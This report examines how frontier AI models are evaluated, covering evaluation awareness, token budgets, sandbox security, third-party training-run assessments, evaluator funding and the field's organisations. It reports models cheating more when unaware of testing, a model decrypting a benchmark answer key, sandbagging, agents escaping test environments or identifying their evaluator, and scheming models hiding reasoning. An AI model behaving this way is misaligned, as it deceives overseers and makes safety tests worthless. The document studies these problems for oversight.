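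Counting how often models mention being tested may be getting less useful. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a LessWrong post, notes that GPT-5.6 mentioned tests less often than GPT-5.5 did in Apollo's tests of covert action. It suggests that the newer model may recognize such tests so easily that it no longer needs to say so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 therefore also draws on the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores how strongly awareness of being tested influenced a choice the model made. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with Apollo's 33%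 because the methods differ. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Two studies from November 2026 tried to measure that effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what people usually fear. Telling an agent that it was taking a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real objective changed its results substantially, and telling it a wrong objective changed them substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use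 was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the objective.

The other study gives more support to the usual fear that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying it was part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at the test's objective, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's.

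### What does awareness undermine?

When models can recognize tests, good results on propensity tests lose the most value as evidence. A model may behave well whenever it recognizes a test but misbehave otherwise, including in real use. If it recognizes a third of tests, a well-behaved model is three times as likely to pass any given test, so a pass is useful evidence of good behavior. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.1. If it recognizes every test, both models always pass, so a pass is no evidence of which model is being tested. Adding more tests helps only if the new ones lack the cues that made the old ones recognizable.

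Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, because models give invalid justifications for that belief. OpenAI's results complicate this, because a model that misreads a test's purpose may look less safe than it is in use.

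Evaluation awareness affects capability scores less, because a model that tries its best shows what it can do whether or not it knows it is being tested. But a model that recognizes a test may sandbag or look for the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answer key, so its score on those questions did not measure search skill.

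### How much computing should an agent get?

Every token an agent reads or writes takes computation, so evaluators cap the total to keep tests affordable. A run that reaches the cap counts as a failure, though the agent might have succeeded with a higher one. AISI wrote in March 2026 that until recently the cap seldom mattered in cybersecurity tests, because many agents soon lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Newer agents can benefit from much higher caps.

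AISI measured the effect in a study published around the start of July 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarizes the study, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The team tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the software summarized earlier work when the record became too long. The team added existing data from two of AISI's cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

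Their measure is a curve:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

For a task marked right or wrong, sᵢ is 1 if attempt i ever produced a correct answer, and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used by then. The last term is 1 if κᵢ is within the budget t, and 0 otherwise. S(t) is the share of the N attempts that succeed within t tokens. An ordinary benchmark score is one point on this curve, and if the curve is still rising at the token cap, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

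| Benchmark | Usual published budget, in tokens | AISI's budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
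| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Where the table gives the usual budget as a range, the gain is measured from the upper end. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. AISI's summary reports a larger gain for the two software benchmarks, about 25%, because it measures from one million tokens. Many published tests already allow more than that, so the table is a better guide to what they miss. About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million.

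The scoring is generous because an attempt counts as a success if any of its answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues used only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The curves therefore show what someone who can recognize a correct answer could get from the agent. They are a better measure of its usefulness to an attacker, who can see whether a break-in has worked, than to a patient who wants medical advice.

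### What happens to comparisons and trends?

Token budgets also affect time horizons such as METR's. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the leading models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14.

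Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. Two models need the same budget for a fair comparison, and even then most of the difference between them may not show up if the budget is small. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, which the averages don't show.

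The effect of budget on measured horizons matters for rules with fixed thresholds. METR suggested in 2024 that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. In AISI's study, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes at the smaller budget and 4 hours at the larger. METR's threshold does not apply directly to these figures because AISI and METR calculate horizons differently, but any such threshold needs to specify a budget. It may also need regular revision, because falling prices let more people afford larger budgets.

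Kapoor and colleagues raised the issue of cost in July 2024, but they were mainly worried about overestimating agents, because repeated attempts can make a simple agent look sophisticated. Reporting results across the whole range of budgets helps prevent both overestimates and underestimates. This is expensive, so AISI is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which spending more no longer helps a model solve harder tasks.

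### Who is safe from the test?

In 2024 AISI's main security concern was protecting its tests, for example from developers logging the questions. Agents with tools created a different danger. In 2026, agents being tested at several organizations caused incidents outside their test environments. AISI had one of these incidents and paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI had tightened its controls on agents' internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of its tests and the environments they run in. With this first phase complete, AISI could resume most of its evaluation work.

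Safer testing may be somewhat less accurate. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so an agent tested without it may seem less capable than it would be if an attacker used it. A closed environment can also look more artificial, which makes the test easier to recognize. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, does not necessarily conceal who is running the test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

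Outside evaluators' access to models is another weak point. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, examined how to protect it. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, access arrangements vary enormously between countries and companies, and there is no common framework for them. AISI and Apollo have both asked for evaluators to have more access, which would make protecting it more important.

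### Should outsiders examine the training too?

Apollo Research, which had called for better tests, argued in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (5 July 2026) that testing finished models would not be enough. It was concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model could pass every final test if it misbehaved only when nobody could catch it and its reasoning did not give it away.

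Apollo thinks such a model might be easier to catch earlier. A model that is still learning to deceive its trainers would probably make visible mistakes and spell out its reasoning. Further training could then teach it when to hold back, while pressure to keep its reasoning short could remove the written evidence. Apollo proposed that outsiders assess the stage of training that turns a raw model into a product, in three ways:

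- **Checkpoint evaluations** test intermediate versions of the model. The developer could run an outsider's tests itself and return the records, which Apollo says could start right away.
- **Data inspections** examine the training examples, tasks and rewards. They could show whether training had actually rewarded scheming, which a separate test cannot.
- **Process reviews** examine the developer's record of what went wrong and how it responded. If a developer trains on more pleasant-looking reasoning whenever it finds something alarming, the reasoning gradually stops being good evidence.

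Anthropic's 2023 policy already required testing during training, and AISI suggested in October 2024 that evaluators test models at intervals, including during training. Apollo added a demand that outsiders see the data and decisions behind the model. It argued that developers have little commercial reason to look for well-hidden scheming, and that nobody else can check their assurances. Assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

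Secrecy is an obstacle because, although developers can keep bulk data on their own computers, an evaluator who learns a valuable training method cannot unlearn it. Apollo would rely on confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do, and begin with old training runs or limited portions of data. That seems workable, though Apollo has an interest in the answer because it plans to do such assessments itself.

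Another objection is that a model's history should not matter, because only the released model can harm the public. The LessWrong version of the proposal accepts this for faults that are easy to find in the final model, such as the use of slurs, but convincingly rejects it for faults that a model can hide.

The lack of a proven method is a harder objection to answer. Apollo concedes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model of this kind emerge in practice, so nobody knows what the warning signs look like or how many false alarms an assessment would produce. Intermediate versions may also recognize tests. The LessWrong post gives only a little over a 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards. That chance is high enough to justify checkpoint tests that take few resources, but a developer could reasonably ask for better evidence before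 opening its training data. One way to get that evidence would be to train some models to scheme and see whether assessors can identify them without being told which they are. AISI has used a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

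## Who paid for outside research on evaluation?

Most of the grant money on public record came from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. AI developers supplied much of the rest by contributing to a joint fund and hiring evaluators directly.

Apollo Research asked for such grants in January 2024, but two of the three largest programmes had opened the previous autumn. Apollo's influence is easier to see in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* from early 2025, which lists Apollo's post and Miller's paper on error bars as useful earlier work and thanks Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, for comments on drafts. Open Philanthropy might still have funded the same research without the calls.

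### What funders promised and what they awarded

Money for the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* came from the industry body's four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), three philanthropic organizations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. METR and UK AISI offered bounties for tasks that outsiders built. In July 2024 Anthropic offered grants to outside organizations with better ways to measure advanced capabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024). Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, later announced its own program in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025).

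| Funder and opening date | Sum announced | Sum awarded or paid | What the funder wanted | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, October 2023 | Over $10 million | Over $5 million to 11 grantees in the second round | Safety research, including independent evaluations | A virology test and a bacterial-threat test |
| Open Philanthropy, November 2023 | $0.3–3 million per grant | $25 million by July 2024 | Benchmarks of agents on consequential real-world tasks | LAB-Bench, Cybench and others |
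| METR, by March 2024 | $300 per hour a professional would need for the task | Over $100,000 | Tasks that reveal dangerous abilities in agents | Closed to new tasks in November 2024 |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | No total | No public figure found | Tests of advanced capabilities and risks | No public list of recipients found |
| AISI, November 2024 | £3,000–15,000 per successful task, plus £2,000 for computing | Not stated in the call | Tests of autonomous agents, and better scaffolds | Not stated in the call |
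| Open Philanthropy, early 2025 | No total | Not stated in the call | Harder benchmarks, a science of evaluations, better access for outsiders | Closed in April 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences, February 2025 | $10 million | Over $10 million to 27 projects | Methods for testing and evaluating large models | Projects under way |

None of these figures shows how much the recipients spent. Some grants run for two years, and the AI Safety Fund still had an unspecified amount left in December 2025.

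METR based its bounty payments on how long a task would take a professional, which encouraged people to submit long tasks. At its standard rate, $100,000 buys tasks that would take a professional about 330 hours in total. For its own bounty, AISI expected to pay £100–200 for each hour a contributor spent building the test, regardless of how long the task would take.

Britain also ran a larger grant scheme, which AISI distinguished from its evaluation bounty. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* announced money for "systemic" safety, meaning the protection of society and infrastructure from AI's effects. AISI chose 20 projects from over 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000, so that round awarded at most £4 million of the £8.5 million. Some projects may have included testing, but the announcements give no figure for it.

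Anthropic said it started its initiative because demand for good safety evaluations was "outpacing the supply", according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted that it was unclear how the company would share the tests it paid for. Outsiders can't tell how much the programme added to the field without a budget or a list of recipients.

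### What Open Philanthropy's money bought

In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks with high construct validity, some highly consequential tasks, and scores that would rise gradually as agents improved. It hoped to fund tests whose hardest tasks would take an expert several hours or more. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at almost everything within twenty years, while others expected modest effects. Open Philanthropy wanted results that would change either group's mind.

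The largest programme of the period would not fund question-and-answer tests, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or tests of fairness and values. It also excluded trials that measured AI's wider effects on people at work. It therefore could not pay for much of the research on users that Weidinger and colleagues wanted.

Open Philanthropy and its main funder, the foundation Good Ventures, publish records of individual grants. Eleven grants from the programme total $15.6 million. About half, $7.9 million, paid for five benchmarks of hacking or other cyber operations, at Stanford, New York University, the University of Maryland, the University of Illinois and the organization Straumli. The Center for Open Science received $1.7 million to test whether models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a test of web-based work by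 engineers, managers and accountants.

Some of the money went to critics of existing tests. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a co-author of *AI Agents That Matter*, led an $863,143 project to test skill at AI research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, who worked with Burden on the survey of evaluation schools, co-led a $517,693 data-science benchmark through Cambridge in America.

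The forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected that at least two grants went to professors who were building agents. One was $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton, whose stated goal was "to build intelligent agents". People who build agents are well placed to test them, but they can also use a good benchmark to see what to improve. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that its benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, and judged it real but outweighed by the benefits.

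The 2025 call invited proposals for new benchmarks and for research on how scores change with better prompts and more computation, whether cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones, and whether anyone can detect that a developer has trained a model to do badly on a test. It also invited work on ways for outsiders to test a model securely.

### From a grant to a test in use

Three of the funded tests can be traced from grant to use. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* (2024) records a grant of $2,946,250 over two years to FutureHouse, a nonprofit that aims to build semi-autonomous AI scientists. FutureHouse published LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, but kept 20% of the tasks private to check for training-data contamination.

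Stanford received almost the same amount, $2.9 million, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024). Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) consists of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. The first human team to solve each task took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours, which gives evaluators a measure of difficulty. The benchmark came out in August 2024, a month after the recorded award, so much of the work was probably complete before the award, and the $2.9 million should not be read as the cost of Cybench alone.

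The British and American institutes soon used both benchmarks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which cites the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The call also says that neither test stayed hard enough for long. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of five LAB-Bench categories, and Cybench did not directly test whether a model could find the most valuable kinds of unknown software flaw.

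The developers' joint fund paid for the third test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions, many with photographs or micrographs, about solving practical problems in virus research. The Frontier Model Forum offers it to safety teams, regulators and academics in *Latest from the FMF*. According to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025), Open Philanthropy later added $37,000 to measure how groups of experts do on it, since a single virologist may be too low a standard.

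The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the virology test and part of LAB-Bench among the tests Anthropic used to decide which AI Safety Level a model required. Anthropic had helped pay for a test that it used on its own models, although an outside body ran the fund at the time. The listing doesn't show whether the results changed a decision.

### What changed in 2026

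The biggest new sum was $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in October 2026 as general support, not tied to a specific project. This was almost as much as the $25.1 million it had given Epoch since 2022, and almost as much as the total for the agent-benchmark programme. Epoch also studies computing, energy and economic trends, so only part of the money will pay for evaluation.

Schmidt Sciences' second funding call, which closed on 17 May, included better measurement among its three aims, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Smaller projects could receive up to $1 million and larger ones $5 million or more, Cummings (2026) reported.

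Private donors paid for some of the tests needed to enforce the EU's legal requirement for AI evaluations. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave Apart Research $200,000 to develop measures of manipulation by AI for the EU AI Office before the Office's enforcement powers began in August. Founders Pledge also funded FAR.AI's work on the same subject for the Office's consortium.

Developers gave more to the related field of alignment research, which studies how to make models behave as intended. OpenAI and Microsoft joined Anthropic as backers of AISI's Alignment Project, whose funding reached £27 million in 2026. Counting that money as evaluation funding would exaggerate the evaluation field's resources.

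### How concentrated is the funding?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, traced the funding for the evaluations that developers reported. It covered 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. The researchers matched every evaluation in the cards to the organization that carried it out, and then matched those organizations to their funders.

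Of the 519 evaluations in one mapping, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly 166 with outside involvement. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' system cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Most of the funding came from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

The researchers also found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This is weak evidence that the concentration is unusual, because grantmakers differ greatly in size and choose their subjects deliberately. Comparing it with funding in drug testing or aviation would be a better test.

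The count has other limits. A short automated quiz and a months-long laboratory study each count as one evaluation. A developer can run a test that outsiders built, as Anthropic can with the virology test, so the same test can be internal or external depending on whether one classifies it by who ran it or who wrote it. An evaluator's funders may have had no involvement in the test reported in a system card.

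The study's largest gap is undisclosed funding, because it could trace only what evaluators and funders had made public. Epoch AI discloses more than most, but it publishes amounts for the donations it receives and not for its paid work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so researchers cannot work out what share of its income comes from that work. If other evaluators leave out commercial contracts entirely, the study will understate how often developers pay.

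### When the developer pays or grants access

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, where earlier models had scored below 2%. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call notes that OpenAI ran the test itself, used much more computation and had access to the benchmark. On 20 December Epoch revealed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation. A contractor complained that many contributors had not been told about this support, according to the TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI*.

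None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But readers who learned of the funding only when the result came out had reason to wonder whether it did, and they could not tell from the score alone. Epoch now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to its data. It prefers work that it can publish with full control over the content.

A developer also has influence over evaluators it does not pay, because it decides who may test an unreleased model and which results to feature. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results can help a company by making its product look powerful. This argument implies that evaluators could face pressure to exaggerate dangers, as well as the more commonly feared pressure on paid evaluators to play them down.

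Several proposals address parts of the problem. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) call for evaluation reports to disclose who the auditor is and what access it had. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point to conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, proposed in 2025. These cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. The Oxford memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends accreditation and a broker between evaluators and companies. Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to adopt, but readers only learn from it that a conflict exists.

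Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing. It cites the collapse of Enron as a warning about auditors who rely on their clients. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stressed that the Meridian Institute independently administered the AI Safety Fund, which is also pooled. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Pooling still kept any one company from paying its own evaluator directly, but the Forum, the developers' own association, now managed the money.

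Technical measures could reduce how much trust access requires. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The partners published the method but no score. An earlier demonstration, by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and AISI, used GPT-2, an old model, and substituted five rows of harmless data for a secret biosecurity test. Such methods can keep a developer from learning the test questions, but evaluators still need the developer's cooperation to use these methods.

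The main reply to critics of developer funding is that few others can pay. Tech Policy Press itself calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". Researchers can also become dependent on donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an opinion newsletter, estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed 30–40% of all tracked money for AI safety research since 2017. The essay *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* warns that a dominant donor is a single point of failure, and recalls the damage done when the FTX Foundation, another large donor, collapsed in 2022.

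At least one philanthropic funder also had a personal tie to an evaluator. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its 2023 call that the official in charge was married to the founder of the organization where METR began. The call named METR's tasks as an example of eligible work, but that does not show METR received any of the money.

When a donor funds an evaluator, the developer no longer controls the evaluator's income, but it still controls access to unreleased models. Under the White House accord, developers will also hire their own auditors, so rules against pay that depends on an audit's result would help.

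## Where did evaluation researchers organize?

Grants paid for individual tests, but researchers who wanted to change how the field tests models also needed somewhere to publish and meet. The NeurIPS conference opened a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 for work that often did not fit among papers on new algorithms. The track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS. Of the papers it accepted, 84% introduced a new dataset, so at most 16% only examined existing tests or proposed better methods.

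For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track the Evaluations and Datasets track and called evaluation "a scientific object in its own right". Its call for papers invited critiques of existing benchmarks, attempts to reproduce earlier evaluations, studies of saturation, and negative results. Anyone submitting a dataset has to explain which claims it can support and under what assumptions, much as Wallach and Bean and their colleagues had wanted. NeurIPS attributed the change to continuing concerns about reproducibility and comparability. It named none of the earlier calls, so their influence is plausible but unproven. If the new scope changes what researchers do, the 84% figure should fall.

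Some of the calls were also published in position-paper tracks, which accept papers that argue for a view, so a researcher can criticize current practice without running a new experiment. ICML's position-paper track published the longer of the two papers by Wallach and colleagues, as well as Bowyer and colleagues' case against the usual error bars on small tests. Reviewers of such papers judge the argument, so acceptance does not show that the proposed method produces better tests.

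### The EvalEval Coalition

The EvalEval Coalition, short for "evaluating evaluations", is hosted by the University of Edinburgh, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes AI models and datasets. On the website of its *Evaluation Cards* project, the coalition says its community has more than 500 people. An earlier coalition page lists 12 organizers, seven from the three hosts and the rest from universities and two smaller companies.

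The EvalEval Coalition began with AI's effects on society. Its first major product, a framework for assessing social impact, became a chapter in an Oxford handbook. It then ran an official NeurIPS workshop on 15 December 2024, which it described in *Evaluating Evaluations*. NeurIPS had encouraged researchers to consider the harm their work might do, but there was no standard way to assess that harm. The coalition accepted very short papers for the workshop and aimed to bring in people from outside machine learning.

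A year later the EvalEval Coalition's interests were closer to those of government testers. On 8 December 2025 it held a full-day workshop in San Diego, *Evaluating AI in Practice*, with AISI and the University of California, San Diego. The event page lists 121 attendees. One of the workshop's three themes was how to use statistics to measure uncertainty, combine results and estimate abilities that nobody can observe directly. NeurIPS was also in San Diego that month, but the organizers did not bill the event as a NeurIPS workshop.

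In July 2026 the coalition returned to San Diego for a half-day workshop at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. MCML's *ACL 2026 Workshop on Evaluating Evaluations* (2026) lists awards and a shared task in which participants would help build a standardized database of evaluation results. Every Eval Ever, the coalition's common format for results, has the same purpose. Ten of the 11 people credited with Every Eval Ever are also among the 48 credited with Evaluation Cards, the coalition's system for presenting those results, so a fairly small core seems to do much of the published work.

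Other researchers organized their own meetings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* announced a first workshop for 9 October 2026, alongside the language-model conference COLM. Each paper was to receive at least three anonymous reviews, and authors could still publish elsewhere. The organizers also ran a competition to predict a model's answers from a small number of observations, which directly tests the predictive power that Burden thought average scores lacked. A free one-day symposium on evaluating agents took place in New York in November, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Symposium*.

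### An older community

The AI Evaluation Digest, a free monthly newsletter, was already running when Apollo Research called for a science of evaluations in January 2024. A small group of researchers chooses and comments on new work, some of it their own, without submissions or peer review. José Hernández-Orallo, who worked with Burden on the survey of evaluation schools, contributes to it.

The AI Evaluation Digest's contributors had answered Apollo with a comment about reinventing the wheel, and they were still making the point two years later. In the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), they discussed research on whether graders can be trusted and added that measurement scientists had long insisted on reliability and construct validity. They said the paper by Rabanser and colleagues on agent reliability concluded "what everybody knew", and wondered why so many people were putting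 "Science" in their titles. This is a little unfair, since Rabanser and colleagues measured how much reliability had improved across 15 models. Even so, the Digest regularly reminds newcomers of older research that many of the calls barely mention.

### Groups formed around practice

Four other groups concentrate on what developers and evaluators should do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that now runs the AI Safety Fund, was founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024. By the end of July 2026, it had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, listed in its *Publications*. Five of the briefs have "evaluations" in the title. The first of these, from July 2024, covers early best practices, and the most recent covers tests in several languages for weapons and cyber risks. Two of the technical reports cover capability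 assessments and outside assessments.

The Frontier Model Forum's reports describe what companies already do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* offers a "field-wide perspective" that does not represent any one organization's methods, so outsiders cannot use it to learn which member follows which practice. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate".

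The Frontier Model Forum's descriptions of industry practice may still influence standards and regulation. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked NIST to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose models to its planned testing standard, and cited the Forum's own reports as a record of the relevant practices. The Forum also helps define the industry best practices that large developers must address under California's SB 53.

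The AI Evaluator Forum represents the outside testers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The forum has twelve member organizations, and on 4 December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Under the standard, the company whose system is being tested may not control the evaluator organizationally or financially, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest.

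In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, called for evaluators to control what they publish and take no payment that depends on their findings. Under its terms, companies should give evaluators the same access as senior staff doing similar work, use more than one evaluating organization, and not retaliate over unflattering results. Companies could redact findings before publication, but only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or privacy. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first, and Transluce later counted more than 200.

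The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that wants outside audits of every frontier developer. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched it publicly in January 2026. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. In *Scaling Laws*, an interview for Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he argued for examining the organization that builds the models instead of one model at a time.

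MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, is best known for its tests of computing speed. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which grades chatbots on their replies to hazardous prompts in 12 categories. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts private. One of its working groups also developed Croissant, the machine-readable format that NeurIPS requires for describing datasets.

### One community or several?

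The same people turn up in many of these groups. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, who worked on Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks, was a listed speaker for the AI Evaluator Forum's launch and the Stanford lab's workshop. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* also listed staff of METR, AVERI, RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and a former acting director of CAISI. The panel at the Stanford lab's workshop included Wallach, Deb Raji (a co-author of Weidinger and colleagues' paper) and a member of the testing firm Vals AI. Joaquin Vanschoren, a chair of the NeurIPS track, and Mubashara Akhtar, an author of Evaluation Cards, helped write the Croissant format.

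The open letter drew signatories from a wider range of groups, including Hernández-Orallo from the Digest, Brundage, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, and a policy researcher at METR. But signing a letter takes little effort, and all of them signed in a personal capacity. Joint authorship is a better sign of collaboration, although it too can exaggerate agreement. AVERI's founding paper had contributors from dozens of organizations, and Brundage (2026) warned that being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

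The groups look like separate communities whose senior members know one another. Their membership overlaps less below the leadership. Evaluation Cards has 48 authors, and only Biderman is among the first 50 people listed under the letter. The groups also have different agendas. EvalEval works mostly on public benchmark results and social impact, while the AI Evaluator Forum and AVERI focus on access to companies and independence from them. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous systems.

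Close ties can also be a weakness. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced funders and staff shared by AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and the AI Evaluator Forum's members. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust oil-industry monitors with similar connections. The links do not show that anyone changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman objects to the structure, whatever the individuals intend. But the test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning of a conflict, and some probably would in this case.

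### Are there too many checklists?

These groups have produced standards and templates quickly, but it is harder to find people using them. The Digest's February 2026 issue alone reported a checklist for planning an evaluation, a project to build consensus on evaluation practice, a map of concepts and the instruments that measure them, and Every Eval Ever. Twelve days after the open letter on embedded evaluators, Apollo Research published its own terms in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI also had its own principles for outside assessments.

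Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that many resources for evaluating AI already existed but few were operational or covered the whole process. In response, they designed a new resource and ran early tests of it.

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum names METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters of the AEF-1 standard. All three had speakers at its launch, so their adoption is little evidence of whether the standard will spread beyond its promoters.

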